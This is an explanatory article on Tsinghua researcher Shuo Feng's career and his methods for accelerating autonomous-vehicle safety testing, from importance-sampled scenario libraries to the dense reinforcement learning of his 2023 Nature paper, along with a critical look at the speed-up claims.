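# Shuo Feng: career and research on testing the safety of autonomous vehicles

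## Who is Shuo Feng, and what problem does he work on?

Shuo Feng (封硕) is an associate professor in the Department of Automation at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies the safety of autonomous vehicles (AVs), particularly how to measure how often they crash. He is the first author of a 2023 *Nature* paper on dense reinforcement learning, a way of training simulated traffic so that testers can measure an AV's crash rate roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than they could with ordinary traffic. Much of his research comes from a long collaboration with Henry Liu, a transportation engineer at the University of Michigan, whom Feng joined as a visiting doctoral student in 2017.

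### Career

Feng entered Tsinghua's automation department in 2010, earned his bachelor's degree in 2014 and stayed for a doctorate in control science under Yi Zhang, which he finished in 2019. He spent 2017 to 2019 at Michigan, supervised by Liu, who is also a Tsinghua graduate. According to Liu's group, the Mobility Transformation Lab, Liu was on leave from Michigan between July 2017 and August 2019 as a chief scientist at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. That covers nearly all of Feng's visit, so some of the supervision was presumably remote.

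After his doctorate, Feng stayed in Ann Arbor as a postdoctoral researcher in Liu's group, then called the Michigan Traffic Lab, from 2019 to 2021. He spent the next year as an assistant research scientist at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI). *Shuo Feng*, a staff profile from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation (CCAT), which Liu directs, lists both posts.

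Feng returned to Tsinghua University in 2022 as an assistant professor and became an associate professor in 2025. He is also deputy director of its Institute of Systems Engineering. These details come from his Chinese faculty page, *封硕*. His English faculty page, *FENG Shuo*, still lists his earlier title.

Feng has a loose connection with Mcity, Michigan's research partnership and closed test track for connected and automated vehicles. The *Nature* paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* lists him under Michigan's civil and environmental engineering department and UMTRI, with Tsinghua as his present address. Liu is the only author with an Mcity affiliation. Mcity provided the test car and one of the two tracks for the study. When Feng first came to Michigan, Mcity's director was Huei Peng, who was already working on faster safety tests. Zhao and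 Peng (2017) argued that concentrating on dangerous situations could cut the driving a test needs by a factor of 300 to 100,000, so researchers at Michigan were already exploring the general idea before Feng published on it.

His doctoral thesis, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, won second prize in the IEEE Intelligent Transportation Systems Society's 2020 Best Ph.D. Dissertation Award, according to Tsinghua University. The following year, a *Nature Communications* paper he led won an outstanding paper award from INFORMS, the American society for operations research, according to Purdue University's *Paper co-authored by Yiheng Feng receives INFORMS TSL ITS best paper award*. Innovators Under 35's *Shuo Feng* includes him in the 2023 list for China, but Tsinghua University dates the honor to 2024. He has been an academic editor of *Automotive Innovation*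 since 2021 and an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* since 2022. He has also served on the committee for verifying and validating automated driving at SAE, the automotive engineering society.

### Early work on platoons and merging

Feng's thesis was about testing, but most of his first papers were not. His two earliest journal papers dealt with traffic data. One proposed a way to compress traffic-flow records (2017), and the other examined how long past traffic influences later traffic (2018). Yi Zhang co-authored both. X-MOL lists these two papers, but the computer science bibliography dblp does not. At least five other researchers publish under the same name, and dblp lists the Feng from Tsinghua and Michigan as *Shuo Feng 0002*.

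He then studied platoons, lines of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. A long-standing concern is string stability, which means that a disturbance, such as one driver touching the brakes, does not grow as it passes down the line. A common definition requires that the ratio of each car's spacing error to that of the car ahead not exceed 1 at any frequency. Small differences in this ratio compound in a long line. If each car multiplies the error by 1.1, the error is 6.7 times as large after twenty repetitions, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about an eighth.

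Researchers had defined string stability in several ways, and it was unclear how the definitions related to one another. *String stability for vehicular platoon control* (Feng, Zhang and four colleagues, 2019) sets out which definitions are equivalent and compares the methods for checking them. Feng also designed an alternative to model predictive control, a standard approach that keeps recomputing the plan for the next stretch of road, which takes a lot of computing and communication between cars. In his design, feedback corrects small, frequent errors and keeps each car inside a "tube", a sequence of allowed sets around the planned path. The controller computes a new plan only when a larger error occurs. A later version covers platoons in mixed traffic, where the unpredictability of human drivers is the main source of error.

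In the merging problem, cars on a highway and cars on an entry ramp have to pass through one point, and a planner has to choose the order. Even though cars in the same lane cannot overtake each other, ten cars on the highway and ten on the ramp can merge in 184,756 different orders, and the number grows exponentially as the queues lengthen. In *A Cooperative Driving Strategy for Merging at On-Ramps Based on Dynamic Programming*, Pei, Feng, Zhang and Yao (2019) proved that a planner can find the best order in O(N²) time, where N is the number of cars, so doubling the number of cars roughly quadruples the computing time.

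Dynamic programming makes this possible because many different orders lead to the same situation. If the aim is to get the last car through as early as possible, a planner needs to know only three things about the order so far: how many cars from each lane have gone, which lane went last, and the earliest time that could have happened. With ten cars in each lane, there are at most 242 such situations to examine. Pei, Feng and two colleagues later took a similar approach to intersections without traffic signals.

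The proofs in these papers are possible because the cars cooperate, or at least because the uncertainty about them has a known bound. Neither condition holds for an AV on an open road. Its driving software is often a learned model that outsiders cannot inspect, and the traffic around it is partly random. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) give these as the reasons why conventional software verification and formal proofs of absolute safety are hard to apply, which leaves testing as the way to assess an AV's safety.

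### What counts as ordinary traffic

A vehicle's crash rate depends on the traffic it drives in. Feng's standard is the naturalistic driving environment (NDE), meaning real or simulated traffic in which other road users do the same things, and as often, as in driving data. Real roads qualify automatically. A simulator qualifies only if its drivers make the mistakes human drivers make, and as often, which the usual simulators don't achieve. For example, the default driver models in SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, are designed not to crash.

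For the 2021 paper, Feng and colleagues built a simulated NDE from two Michigan data sets. The larger came from 2,842 vehicles that covered 34.9 million miles around Ann Arbor. Of those vehicles, 98 sedans had equipment to record the distances to neighboring cars and lane markings. The smaller came from 108 drivers who used sixteen instrumented Honda Accords. The team kept only highway driving in daylight on dry roads, at speeds between 20 and 40 meters per second, which left more than 186 million data points.

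They sorted the data into six situations, such as free driving, following another car and cutting in. For each combination of speeds and gaps they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left, one to the right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. The counts give a probability P(u|s) for every action u in every state s. Once per simulated second, each background vehicle (any vehicle in the test traffic other than the AV) draws an action from the matching distribution. The probability of a whole stretch of traffic x is then a product,

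P(x) = P(s(0)) × P(u(0)|s(0)) × P(u(1)|s(1)) × … × P(u(T)|s(T)),

where s(0) is the starting arrangement of cars and T the last time step. This formula matters later, because the faster testing methods work by changing some of its factors.

To check the NDE, the team simulated about 20,000 kilometers of traffic and found that the distributions of speeds and gaps closely matched the data. Two standard driver models did visibly worse, but the comparison was uneven because other researchers had fitted those models to drivers in Virginia and Shanghai, and Feng's team did not have the original data to compare them with. The check also does not fully test the NDE for its intended use, since a simulation can reproduce typical speeds and distances but still misrepresent the rare lapses that cause crashes.

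The model also simplifies driving by assuming that all drivers choose at the same moment and independently of one another, and that every lane change takes exactly one second. Its crash rates are for dry highways in daylight. Feng and Liu set out to extend the approach to city streets, using data from roadside sensors, in *Modeling Naturalistic Driving Environment with High-Resolution Trajectory Data*, a CCAT project awarded in 2022.

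### Why a crash rate is expensive

Once there is an NDE, testers can run n tests, count the m that end in a crash, and estimate the crash rate per test as m/n. Each test in the basic experiments is 400 meters of driving. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019), Feng, Feng and colleagues stop when the relative half-width falls below a chosen threshold. The relative half-width is half the width of the estimate's confidence interval divided by the estimate. The 2021 and 2023 papers use a threshold of 0.3 with 90% confidence, which is loose because it accepts an interval from 0.7 to 1.3 times the estimate.

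The number of tests follows from textbook statistics. If each test ends in a crash with probability p, the standard error of m/n is √(p(1−p)/n), which for very small p is almost exactly √(p/n). At 90% confidence the half-width is 1.645 times that. Dividing by p gives a relative half-width of 1.645/√(np), and setting this equal to 0.3 gives

n ≈ (1.645/0.3)² / p ≈ 30/p.

Since np is the expected number of crashes, the rule means testing until the car has crashed about thirty times. For the main simulated AV in the *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues found a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. At that rate, the formula gives about 1.9 × 10⁸ tests, the figure they report. At 400 meters per test, a rough estimate of the crash rate for a single version of one car takes about 76 million kilometers (47 million miles) of driving. Halving the relative half-width would take four times as many tests.

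The formula is approximate, and the number of tests needed varies from run to run. The two simulated AVs in the 2021 paper reached the threshold after 4.39 × 10⁷ and 1.41 × 10⁸ tests, roughly a quarter fewer than the formula predicts from their crash rates, perhaps because a running estimate can fall below the threshold early by chance. Testing was slow even in simulation. The two runs took about 19 and 65 hours on 500 processor cores, although they used fairly simple models of the cars and did not need to test cameras or other sensors.

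Feng usually introduces the problem with bigger numbers. In Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles*, he cites hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of kilometers per test vehicle. His papers give the same range in miles and take it from *Driving to safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. But that paper is about deaths and injuries, which are much rarer than crashes. Feng and colleagues estimate that average American drivers have crashes of any kind at a rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, so 30/p is about 16 million miles, which a large company could drive.

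It could not easily do so again for every software change, and a changed AV may need a new test from the beginning. Safer cars also need more test driving. Because p is in the denominator, a car with a tenth of the crash rate needs ten times the driving to show it.

Disengagements, which companies testing AVs in California report, are an easier statistic to obtain. They are occasions when the automated system gives up control or the human driver takes it back. Feng and colleagues compare a disengagement rate of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per mile with the human crash rate and conclude that AVs were still much less safe than human drivers. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. They acknowledge criticism that the measure may be biased, but say they use it because it was arguably the only public figure that covered different companies'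 vehicles.

The obvious way to shorten the test without losing precision is to make crashes more common in it. A plain count of crashes would then overstate the danger, so each crash must count for less, in proportion to how much more likely the test made it. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and Feng's testing methods at Michigan build on it.

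## How did he and his Michigan colleagues shorten safety tests before 2023?

To use importance sampling, a tester replaces P(x), the natural probability of a stretch of traffic x, with another probability q(x) that favors dangerous traffic. The tester draws n stretches of traffic from q, runs the AV through each one, and gives every crash a weight

W(x) = P(x)/q(x).

The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by n. The average stays correct because the weight cancels the change in probability: q(x) × P(x)/q(x) = P(x).

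In an invented example, another driver cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 natural tests, and the AV crashes in 1% of those cut-ins and never otherwise. Its crash rate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per test, so observing thirty crashes takes about 3 × 10⁷ tests. If the tester makes the cut-in happen in half of all tests, the AV crashes in 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of them, and each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. The expected estimate is still 0.005 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, but observing thirty crashes now takes about 6,000 tests.

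The estimate is unbiased only if every possible crash has some chance of appearing in the test. A tester who staged a cut-in every time would never see any other kind of crash, and the estimate would be too low however long the testing went on. A small chance is enough to remove the bias, but it can make the estimate erratic. If the AV in the example occasionally crashed without a cut-in, each such crash would have a weight of about 2, ten thousand times the weight of the others. One such crash in 6,000 tests would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁶ to more than 3 × 10⁻⁴. A good q therefore has to be large wherever the AV is likely to crash, which the tester has to guess before testing.

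In earlier Michigan work on lane changes, Ding Zhao, Huei Peng and others improved q by repeatedly testing the particular car, which takes far too many tests when a scenario has many variables. Feng instead worked out most of q beforehand.

### A library of critical scenarios

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, built q from two quantities. One is P(x), how often a scenario occurs on the road, which comes from driving data. The other is P(S|x), the probability that a surrogate model crashes in that scenario. The surrogate is a simple stand-in for the AV, which they fitted to human driving because little data from AVs was public. The product is the scenario's criticality,

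V(x) = P(S|x) × P(x).

Earlier methods often looked for the worst cases. Feng and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting the car, which is extremely dangerous but too rare to matter for evaluating an AV. Some rare scenarios are a thousand times more common than others, and criticality gives priority to the more common ones.

The library contains every scenario whose criticality exceeds a threshold. Most scenarios have a criticality of exactly zero, which usually leaves a search algorithm with no direction to follow. The team therefore guided the search with a smoother score that combines the shortest time to collision with the scenario's distance from common driving. The search starts from many points, then spreads from each critical scenario to its neighbors. During testing, most scenarios come from the library in proportion to their criticality, and a small share ε comes from outside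 it. Sampling outside the library keeps the estimate unbiased when the AV fails in scenarios where the surrogate does not.

Feng and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's chance of crashing were exactly proportional to the AV's in every scenario, the estimate would have no variance and one test would be enough. They acknowledge that no real surrogate can meet this condition. The proof is still useful because it shows that the remaining error comes from the mismatch between the surrogate and the AV.

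Yiheng Feng, then a researcher at UMTRI, is the second author of both parts of the study. Chunhui Yu of Tongji University contributed to the first part. The second adds Shan Bao, a human-factors researcher, and Haowei Sun, who also came to Michigan from Tsinghua. In it, Feng and colleagues tried the method on three simulated cases:

| Case | Event | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with the library | Speed-up | Relative half-width |
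|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Crash | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 | 0.3 |
| Highway exit | Missed exit | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 | 0.2 |
| Car-following | Crash | 18,750,000 | 50 | 375,000 | 0.2 |

The team defined each cut-in scenario by the gap between the cars and their difference in speed when the other car crosses the lane marking. They took the frequency of each combination from 414,770 cut-ins around Ann Arbor. The library included 184 of the 3,420 possible combinations. The tested car was simulated and had adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. A gap of less than one meter counted as a crash.

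By that definition, the car drove poorly. The 96,300 natural tests imply that it crashed about once in every two or three thousand cut-ins. The 98 instrumented sedans that supplied the data met about 4,200 cut-ins each, so a car like this one would have crashed once or twice over the same amount of driving.

The highway-exit case measures whether the car can complete its task, since a very cautious AV may never crash but may also never find a gap. The car has to move one lane to the right and leave the highway within 200 meters, with two background vehicles in the way. The search score rates a scenario as harder when there is less room, in time and position, for the lane change. The library contains 1,895 of about 1.6 million scenarios.

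In the car-following case, the vehicle ahead takes one of 31 accelerations every second for 30 seconds. That gives 31³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to search. But what happens next depends only on the current speed, gap and speed difference, which have 45,885 possible combinations. The team therefore used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to score each possible acceleration in each of these states. Here, the method passed the probability of a crash back from later states to earlier ones. The scoring took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

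Criticality depends on both how dangerous a maneuver is and how often drivers do it. In one state, for example, the test most often makes the leading car brake at 3.4 meters per second squared, although it could brake at 4, because harder braking is more dangerous but less common.

The size of a speed-up depends as much on the baseline as on the method. The cut-in and car-following cases needed almost the same number of tests with the library, 51 and 50, but the car-following speed-up is larger, mostly because the crash was so much rarer in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues attribute the large differences in speed-up mainly to how well the surrogate matched the tested car, which can't explain most of the gap between these two cases.

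A wrong surrogate can still waste many tests, as Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) showed with an adaptive version of the method in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They returned to the cut-in case and chose a different surrogate to make the mismatch prominent. With the library generated from that surrogate, the estimate needed 2,090 tests to reach a relative half-width of 0.2.

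The adaptive version first runs 50 tests, about half of them outside the library, to find where the surrogate is wrong. It records the difference between what the AV did and what the surrogate predicted. A statistical model (Gaussian process regression) uses these differences to estimate the surrogate's errors in untested scenarios, with an uncertainty for each estimate. Because the AV's behavior can change abruptly, from no crash to a crash, the method first estimates which scenarios the surrogate gets wrong, then by how much. It then runs 50 more tests one at a time, mostly choosing the scenario likely to bring the largest improvement, and updates the library after each test.

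Estimating the crash rate then took 21 more tests, for a total of 121. Over 100 repetitions, the average total was 121.44 tests, with a standard deviation of 18.46. The unadapted library needed about 17 times as many tests, but the starting surrogate was bad. The earlier study's 51 tests correspond to about 115 at the stricter precision, so adaptation was roughly as efficient as starting with a better surrogate. Feng and colleagues left open how to adapt the library for scenarios with many variables.

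### Simulated traffic on a real track

A simulated AV is only as realistic as its model, while a test track uses a real car on nearly empty roads. At Mcity, augmented reality adds virtual traffic to the track. The University of Michigan's *Combining real, virtual worlds improves driverless vehicle testing* credits the technology to Liu and Yiheng Feng, not Shuo Feng. Liu and Yiheng Feng described it with Yu, Shaobing Xu and Peng in *An Augmented Reality Environment for Connected and Automated Vehicle Testing and Evaluation* (2018).

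A computer simulates traffic on a digital copy of the track. Roadside radios broadcast each virtual vehicle's position and movement to the real car in the message format that connected cars use. The real car sends its own messages back so the virtual drivers can react to it, and the traffic lights on the track and in the simulation change together. Collisions with virtual vehicles cause no damage. *Mcity Augmented Reality Testing Environment Development* (Liu and Feng, 2023) lists six scenarios, including a virtual driver who runs a red light and a virtual train at a crossing.

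In *Safety assessment of highly automated driving systems in test tracks* (2020), Feng, Feng and colleagues including Xintao Yan, Shengyin Shen and Xu connected this platform to the scenario library. They tested a car with Level 4 automation, which under set conditions needs no human to take over. For cut-ins, they estimated that the assessment was 98,700 times faster than testing on the road.

This setup tests the car's real steering, braking and decisions, which a simulation has to approximate. But the car receives the virtual vehicles as radio messages and its cameras can't see them, so a car that fails to notice a real vehicle could still do well on the test.

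### Changing only a few maneuvers

The library scenarios last at most half a minute and involve one or two background vehicles. On a busy highway, many vehicles choose a maneuver every second, and ordinary importance sampling stops working. The probability of the traffic is the product of the probabilities of all these choices, so the importance weight is also a product, and small variations in its factors multiply.

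Suppose, for illustration, that changing the probabilities of one choice multiplies the weight by a factor with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.1. Nearby vehicles make roughly 95 choices in a 400-meter test. If the probabilities of all 95 are changed and the choices are independent, the variance of the weight is 1.1⁹⁵ − 1, or about 8,600, and a few very large weights would dominate the estimate. If the probabilities of only two are changed, the variance is 0.21.

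In their 2021 *Nature Communications* paper, Shuo Feng, Yan, Sun, Yiheng Feng and Liu therefore left nearly all of the background vehicles' choices unchanged. When a background vehicle behaves naturally, q equals P and its factor is 1. They call the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE).

Once per simulated second, the program scores every maneuver u open to each background vehicle in the current state s. As in the library, criticality is the maneuver's natural probability multiplied by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the AV. The program adds up each vehicle's scores and selects the vehicle with the highest total, C(s), provided it exceeds a threshold. Only that vehicle departs from natural behavior, and it draws its maneuver from

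q(u|s) = ε × P(u|s) + (1 − ε) × V(u|s)/C(s).

Every other vehicle draws from the natural distribution. If no total exceeds the threshold, all of them do.

The first term ensures that any maneuver possible in the NDE stays possible in the test. It also limits the effect of a wrong crash estimate. Since q is never smaller than εP, one adjustment can multiply the weight by at most 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is 0.5.

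For the two simulated AVs, the program made 6.51 and 5.43 adjustments per mile, about 1.7% and 1.5% of the maneuvers by nearby vehicles. That is between one and two per 400-meter test. At the higher rate, a 25-kilometer drive would still contain about a hundred adjustments, and its weights could again vary widely.

Feng and colleagues also prove that the variance of the estimate has two parts. One depends only on the choices the program adjusts, however many others there are. The other grows when the program doesn't adjust choices that matter for crashes. Sparse adjustment therefore works only if a few choices account for most of the danger. As evidence that this condition holds, they cite US data for 2018, in which crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries.

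The first simulated AV, AV-I, used standard rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes, and the second, AV-II, was trained by reinforcement learning. To reach the usual precision of 0.3, AV-I needed 87,400 tests in NADE, about 500 times fewer than in the NDE, and AV-II needed 23,200, about 6,000 times fewer. The weighted crash rates also agreed with the NDE for each of five crash types, within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weighting works, at least in this simulator.

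The size of the speed-up is less certain. When the team repeated the tests ten times at each of three values of ε, the average number of tests ranged from 114,000 to 185,000 for AV-I and from 2,270 to 9,400 for AV-II. That made testing roughly 240 to 385 times faster for AV-I and 15,000 to 62,000 times faster for AV-II. AV-I gained less even though its rules came from the same two driver models as the surrogate, so this similarity does not guarantee a quick test.

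Unequal weights still increased the number of tests needed, too. In NADE, AV-II crashed in 4.6% of tests, nearly 300,000 times as often as in natural traffic. With equal weights, about 650 tests would have been enough to produce thirty crashes.

Feng and colleagues compare AV-I's 513,000 miles per crash with 479,000 for American drivers on highways and conclude that the two are similarly safe. This conclusion holds only if crashes are as common in the simulated NDE as in real traffic.

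NADE handled many more vehicles than the library, but the experiments covered only highways, and the program adjusted at most one vehicle at a time. It also used hand-written rules to estimate danger. The scores for car-following came from reinforcement learning, as before. For other situations, the program predicted the AV's next maneuver from the surrogate, selected the combinations of maneuvers that would leave one car following the other, and averaged their car-following scores. Each new kind of road would need such rules. In the 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues describe earlier scenario-based methods as mainly suited to short segments with few road users, and replace the hand-written rules with a neural network trained by dense reinforcement learning.

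## How does dense reinforcement learning test a vehicle, and what did the 2023 study find?

Dense deep reinforcement learning (D2RL) builds on the 2021 environment, in which one background vehicle at a time may make an adversarial maneuver, such as cutting in front of the AV. In 2021, a fixed formula set the probability of that maneuver. For the *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability for each situation. The paper made the cover of the March 23, 2023 issue, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*.

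Criticality still determines which vehicle may act against the AV and what it may do. The network only sets the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the selected vehicle makes the adversarial maneuver, based on the positions and speeds of the AV and the vehicles around it. The vehicle's other maneuvers share the remaining probability in their natural proportions. Feng and colleagues limited the output to one number to shorten the training, and say that extending it to several vehicles would be straightforward.

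### Learning only from critical moments

In reinforcement learning, a network acts in a simulation, receives a reward and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Each time step in a run, or episode, contributes an estimate of the direction in which to adjust them, called the policy gradient:

q̂(s,a) × ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s, ∇π(a|s) is how that probability changes with the network's parameters, and q̂(s,a) is an estimate of the reward that will follow.

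Reinforcement learning works badly when crashes are very rare, because almost every episode ends with the same reward of zero. Even when an episode includes a crash, most time steps have nothing to do with it and only add noise. This problem is called the "curse of rarity". AI systems had already coped with problems that have enormous numbers of possible states, such as the game of Go, but every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so a program can learn from each one.

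D2RL removes a time step from the training data if nothing the background vehicles do at that moment changes the expected outcome. Feng and colleagues call such a state uncritical and define it by q(s,a) = v(s) for every action a, where q(s,a) is the expected reward after that action and v(s) is the average over all actions. The program then connects each critical state directly to the next critical one and drops any episode that has no critical states.

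Reconnecting the states helps because the program estimates the value of one state partly from the value of the next. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the AV to brake, and 2.8 seconds later, after 28 uncritical steps, a car behind it changed lanes, which led to a collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to pass information about the crash back through all 28 steps, whose estimated values are mostly random early in training, whereas D2RL passes it back in one step.

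The paper's Theorem 1 shows that deleting uncritical states leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The reason is that q(s,a) equals v(s) for every action in such a state, so its average contribution is

Σ π(a|s) × v(s) × ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = v(s) × ∇Σ π(a|s) = v(s) × ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all actions. The deleted steps contribute only noise, so removing them cannot increase the variance of the estimate.

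The theorem also gives a stronger result if the squared gradient terms are as large, on average, in uncritical states as in critical ones. The variance then falls to at most ρ times its original value, where ρ is the share of states that are critical. Feng and colleagues argue that this condition holds early in training, when the network and its value estimates are still random. This is also the stage at which ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck. The condition is less plausible once the network has learned where the rewards come from, so the reduction may be smaller later in training.

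In practice, q(s,a) is unknown in advance, so the program identifies critical states with the criticality score, which is meant to overestimate the chance of a crash within about a second. An overly cautious score makes the program keep some useless data, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies if the score misses states that matter.

Feng and colleagues first tried D2RL on a simpler problem, which was to make an AV crash as often as possible. A network controlled the eight nearest vehicles on a three-lane highway, choosing one of 33 maneuvers for each every 0.1 seconds, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations at each step. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The team trained one network on all the data and another only on critical states, with everything else the same.

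D2RL removed 80.5% of the episodes and 99.3% of the time steps, which reduces the variance by a factor of about 140 according to the stronger result in Theorem 1. The network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never improved, but the one trained with D2RL learned to cause crashes, in one case by surrounding the AV with three cars.

### Training for an accurate estimate

Causing as many crashes as possible is not a good way to measure a crash rate, because the network could concentrate on one easy kind of crash and neglect the rest. The aim is instead to make the weighted estimate vary as little as possible. In importance sampling, the variance of a single weighted result is

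σ² = E[I(x) × W(x)²] − P(A)²,

where I(x) is 1 if test x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, W(x) is the test's weight, and P(A) is the AV's crash rate in natural traffic. The method of testing cannot change P(A), so the network has to reduce the first term.

The training data come from traffic that follows a separate "behavior policy", while the network being trained is the "target policy". Rewriting the first term as an average over the training data gives the reward

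r(x) = −I(x) × W(target policy) × W(behavior policy).

Each W is the test's weight under that policy.

This reward trains the network to favor maneuvers that lead to crashes, even though it penalizes crashes and not safe episodes. The network does not control the training traffic, so it cannot prevent the crashes there. It can only reduce the penalty by making the maneuvers that led to them more likely under its own policy.

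For example, suppose drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once in 100,000 opportunities, and the training traffic makes it 1% of the time. The behavior weight is then 10⁻⁵/0.01 = 0.001. If the network gives the cut-in a probability of 0.001, the network's weight is 0.01 and a resulting crash has a reward of −10⁻⁵. If the network raises the probability to 0.5, the reward is −2 × 10⁻⁸. But raising it makes every other maneuver less likely, which increases the penalty for crashes that follow from those maneuvers, so training has to balance these effects.

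It would be simpler to let the network generate its own training data, but Theorem 2 explains why this can go wrong. If q\* is the ideal testing distribution and q(target) is the network's current one, the best distribution for collecting training data is proportional to

q\*(x)² / q(target)(x).

The training data should therefore contain more of the crashes that the network currently generates too rarely. But if the network generates its own training data, making a maneuver rare also makes the resulting crashes and their penalties rare in the data, so the network's score can improve even as the test gets worse.

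Feng and colleagues saw this happen when the network generated its own data. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the finished environment underestimated how often the AV crashed. They therefore used a fixed behavior policy, in which the selected vehicle makes the adversarial maneuver with a probability of 1% and otherwise behaves naturally. The best policy under Theorem 2 would have to change as the network learns, but the fixed policy worked in all their experiments. They also report that the exact percentage made little difference.

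Such an environment can still be formally unbiased, but a test of ordinary length will probably end before one of the neglected crashes occurs.

### Results in simulation

The basic experiment used a two-lane highway, 400-meter tests and a simulated AV again called AV-I. To reach the usual precision, the team needed an average of 9.1 × 10⁴ tests with D2RL instead of 1.9 × 10⁸ in the NDE, which made testing about 2,100 times faster.

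To check the estimate, they ran many more tests than this. In 3.15 million tests with D2RL, AV-I crashed at a raw rate of 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test, or about 10,100 times. In natural traffic the rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷. For the two to agree, the average weight of a crash must be

(1.58 × 10⁻⁷)/(3.21 × 10⁻³) ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁵,

so each crash counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a natural one. The 10,100 weights then add up to about 0.5, and dividing by 3.15 million tests gives 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ again.

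Feng and colleagues found that the weighted results agreed with natural traffic, within the precision of the test, for the overall crash rate, types of crash, speed differences at impact and near misses. But the benchmark was imprecise, because the 234 million natural tests produced only about 37 crashes, which gives a relative half-width of about 0.27 for the overall rate. That is too few crashes to compare the individual types closely.

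The team then varied the number of lanes and the length of the test. The longest test, 25 kilometers, is about as long as an average one-way commute in the United States. The last column is the number of tests multiplied by their length.

| Simulated highway | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with D2RL | Speed-up | Total distance with D2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 | 36,000 km |
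| 3 lanes, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 | 18,000 km |
| 3 lanes, 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 | 34,000 km |
| 3 lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 | 18,000 km |
| 3 lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 | 45,000 km |

D2RL still worked on the 25-kilometer trips, the hardest case for the importance weights, but the speed-up fell to about 940 times. Almost every trip of that length contained a critical moment, so D2RL could skip only 8.83% of the episodes, compared with 95.7% in the basic experiment. It still skipped 99.76% of the time steps.

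D2RL also worked on a busy four-armed roundabout in Germany, where it needed 3,760 tests instead of 8.91 million. The roundabout result is probably the clearest advance over the 2021 method, whose hand-written rules covered only highways.

It is less clear that D2RL needs fewer tests than the 2021 method on a short stretch of highway. D2RL needed 91,000 tests for AV-I, about as many as the 2021 method needed in its main run. The speed-up was larger in 2023 mainly because the natural baseline was more than four times as long. The two studies used different simulations, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the speed-ups alone do not show that the neural network was better than the earlier formula.

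Testing also sped up by a factor of about a thousand for a second simulated AV, AV-II, even though the team did not retrain the environment for it. This is encouraging for testers who cannot train a new environment for every car.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a study from Feng's group at Tsinghua, warns that the 2021 method may underestimate the crash rate if the surrogate is safe in situations where the tested car is not. The method will rarely test those situations. D2RL also relies on criticality to select the vehicle and the maneuver, so it probably has the same problem.

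### Tests with a real car

Feng and colleagues also tested a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The car drove on a 4-kilometer highway loop at the American Center for Mobility (ACM) in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on city streets at Mcity, with virtual traffic from the augmented-reality platform. The estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests at ACM and 117 at Mcity. The team estimated that natural traffic would require 2.5 × 10⁷ and 2.1 × 10⁷ tests, respectively, which makes D2RL about 160,000 and 180,000 times faster.

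The "10⁵" in the paper's claim that D2RL makes testing 10³ to 10⁵ times faster comes from these two results. They are not comparable with the simulation results, because the team used a simpler traffic model on the tracks. The team expected the full model to require around 10,000 laps even with D2RL, too many for an academic group. The simpler model consisted of randomized versions of two standard driver models, one for following other cars and one for changing lanes. The thousandfold gain in simulation, which is approximate, is therefore the better guide to how D2RL performs in traffic based on driving data.

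The simpler traffic also makes the crash rates hard to interpret. By the 30/p rule, 2.5 × 10⁷ tests correspond to a crash rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per test at ACM. If each test was one lap, that is roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile, about a quarter of the rate Feng and colleagues give for average American drivers. A research car running open-source software is unlikely to have been four times safer than the average American driver.

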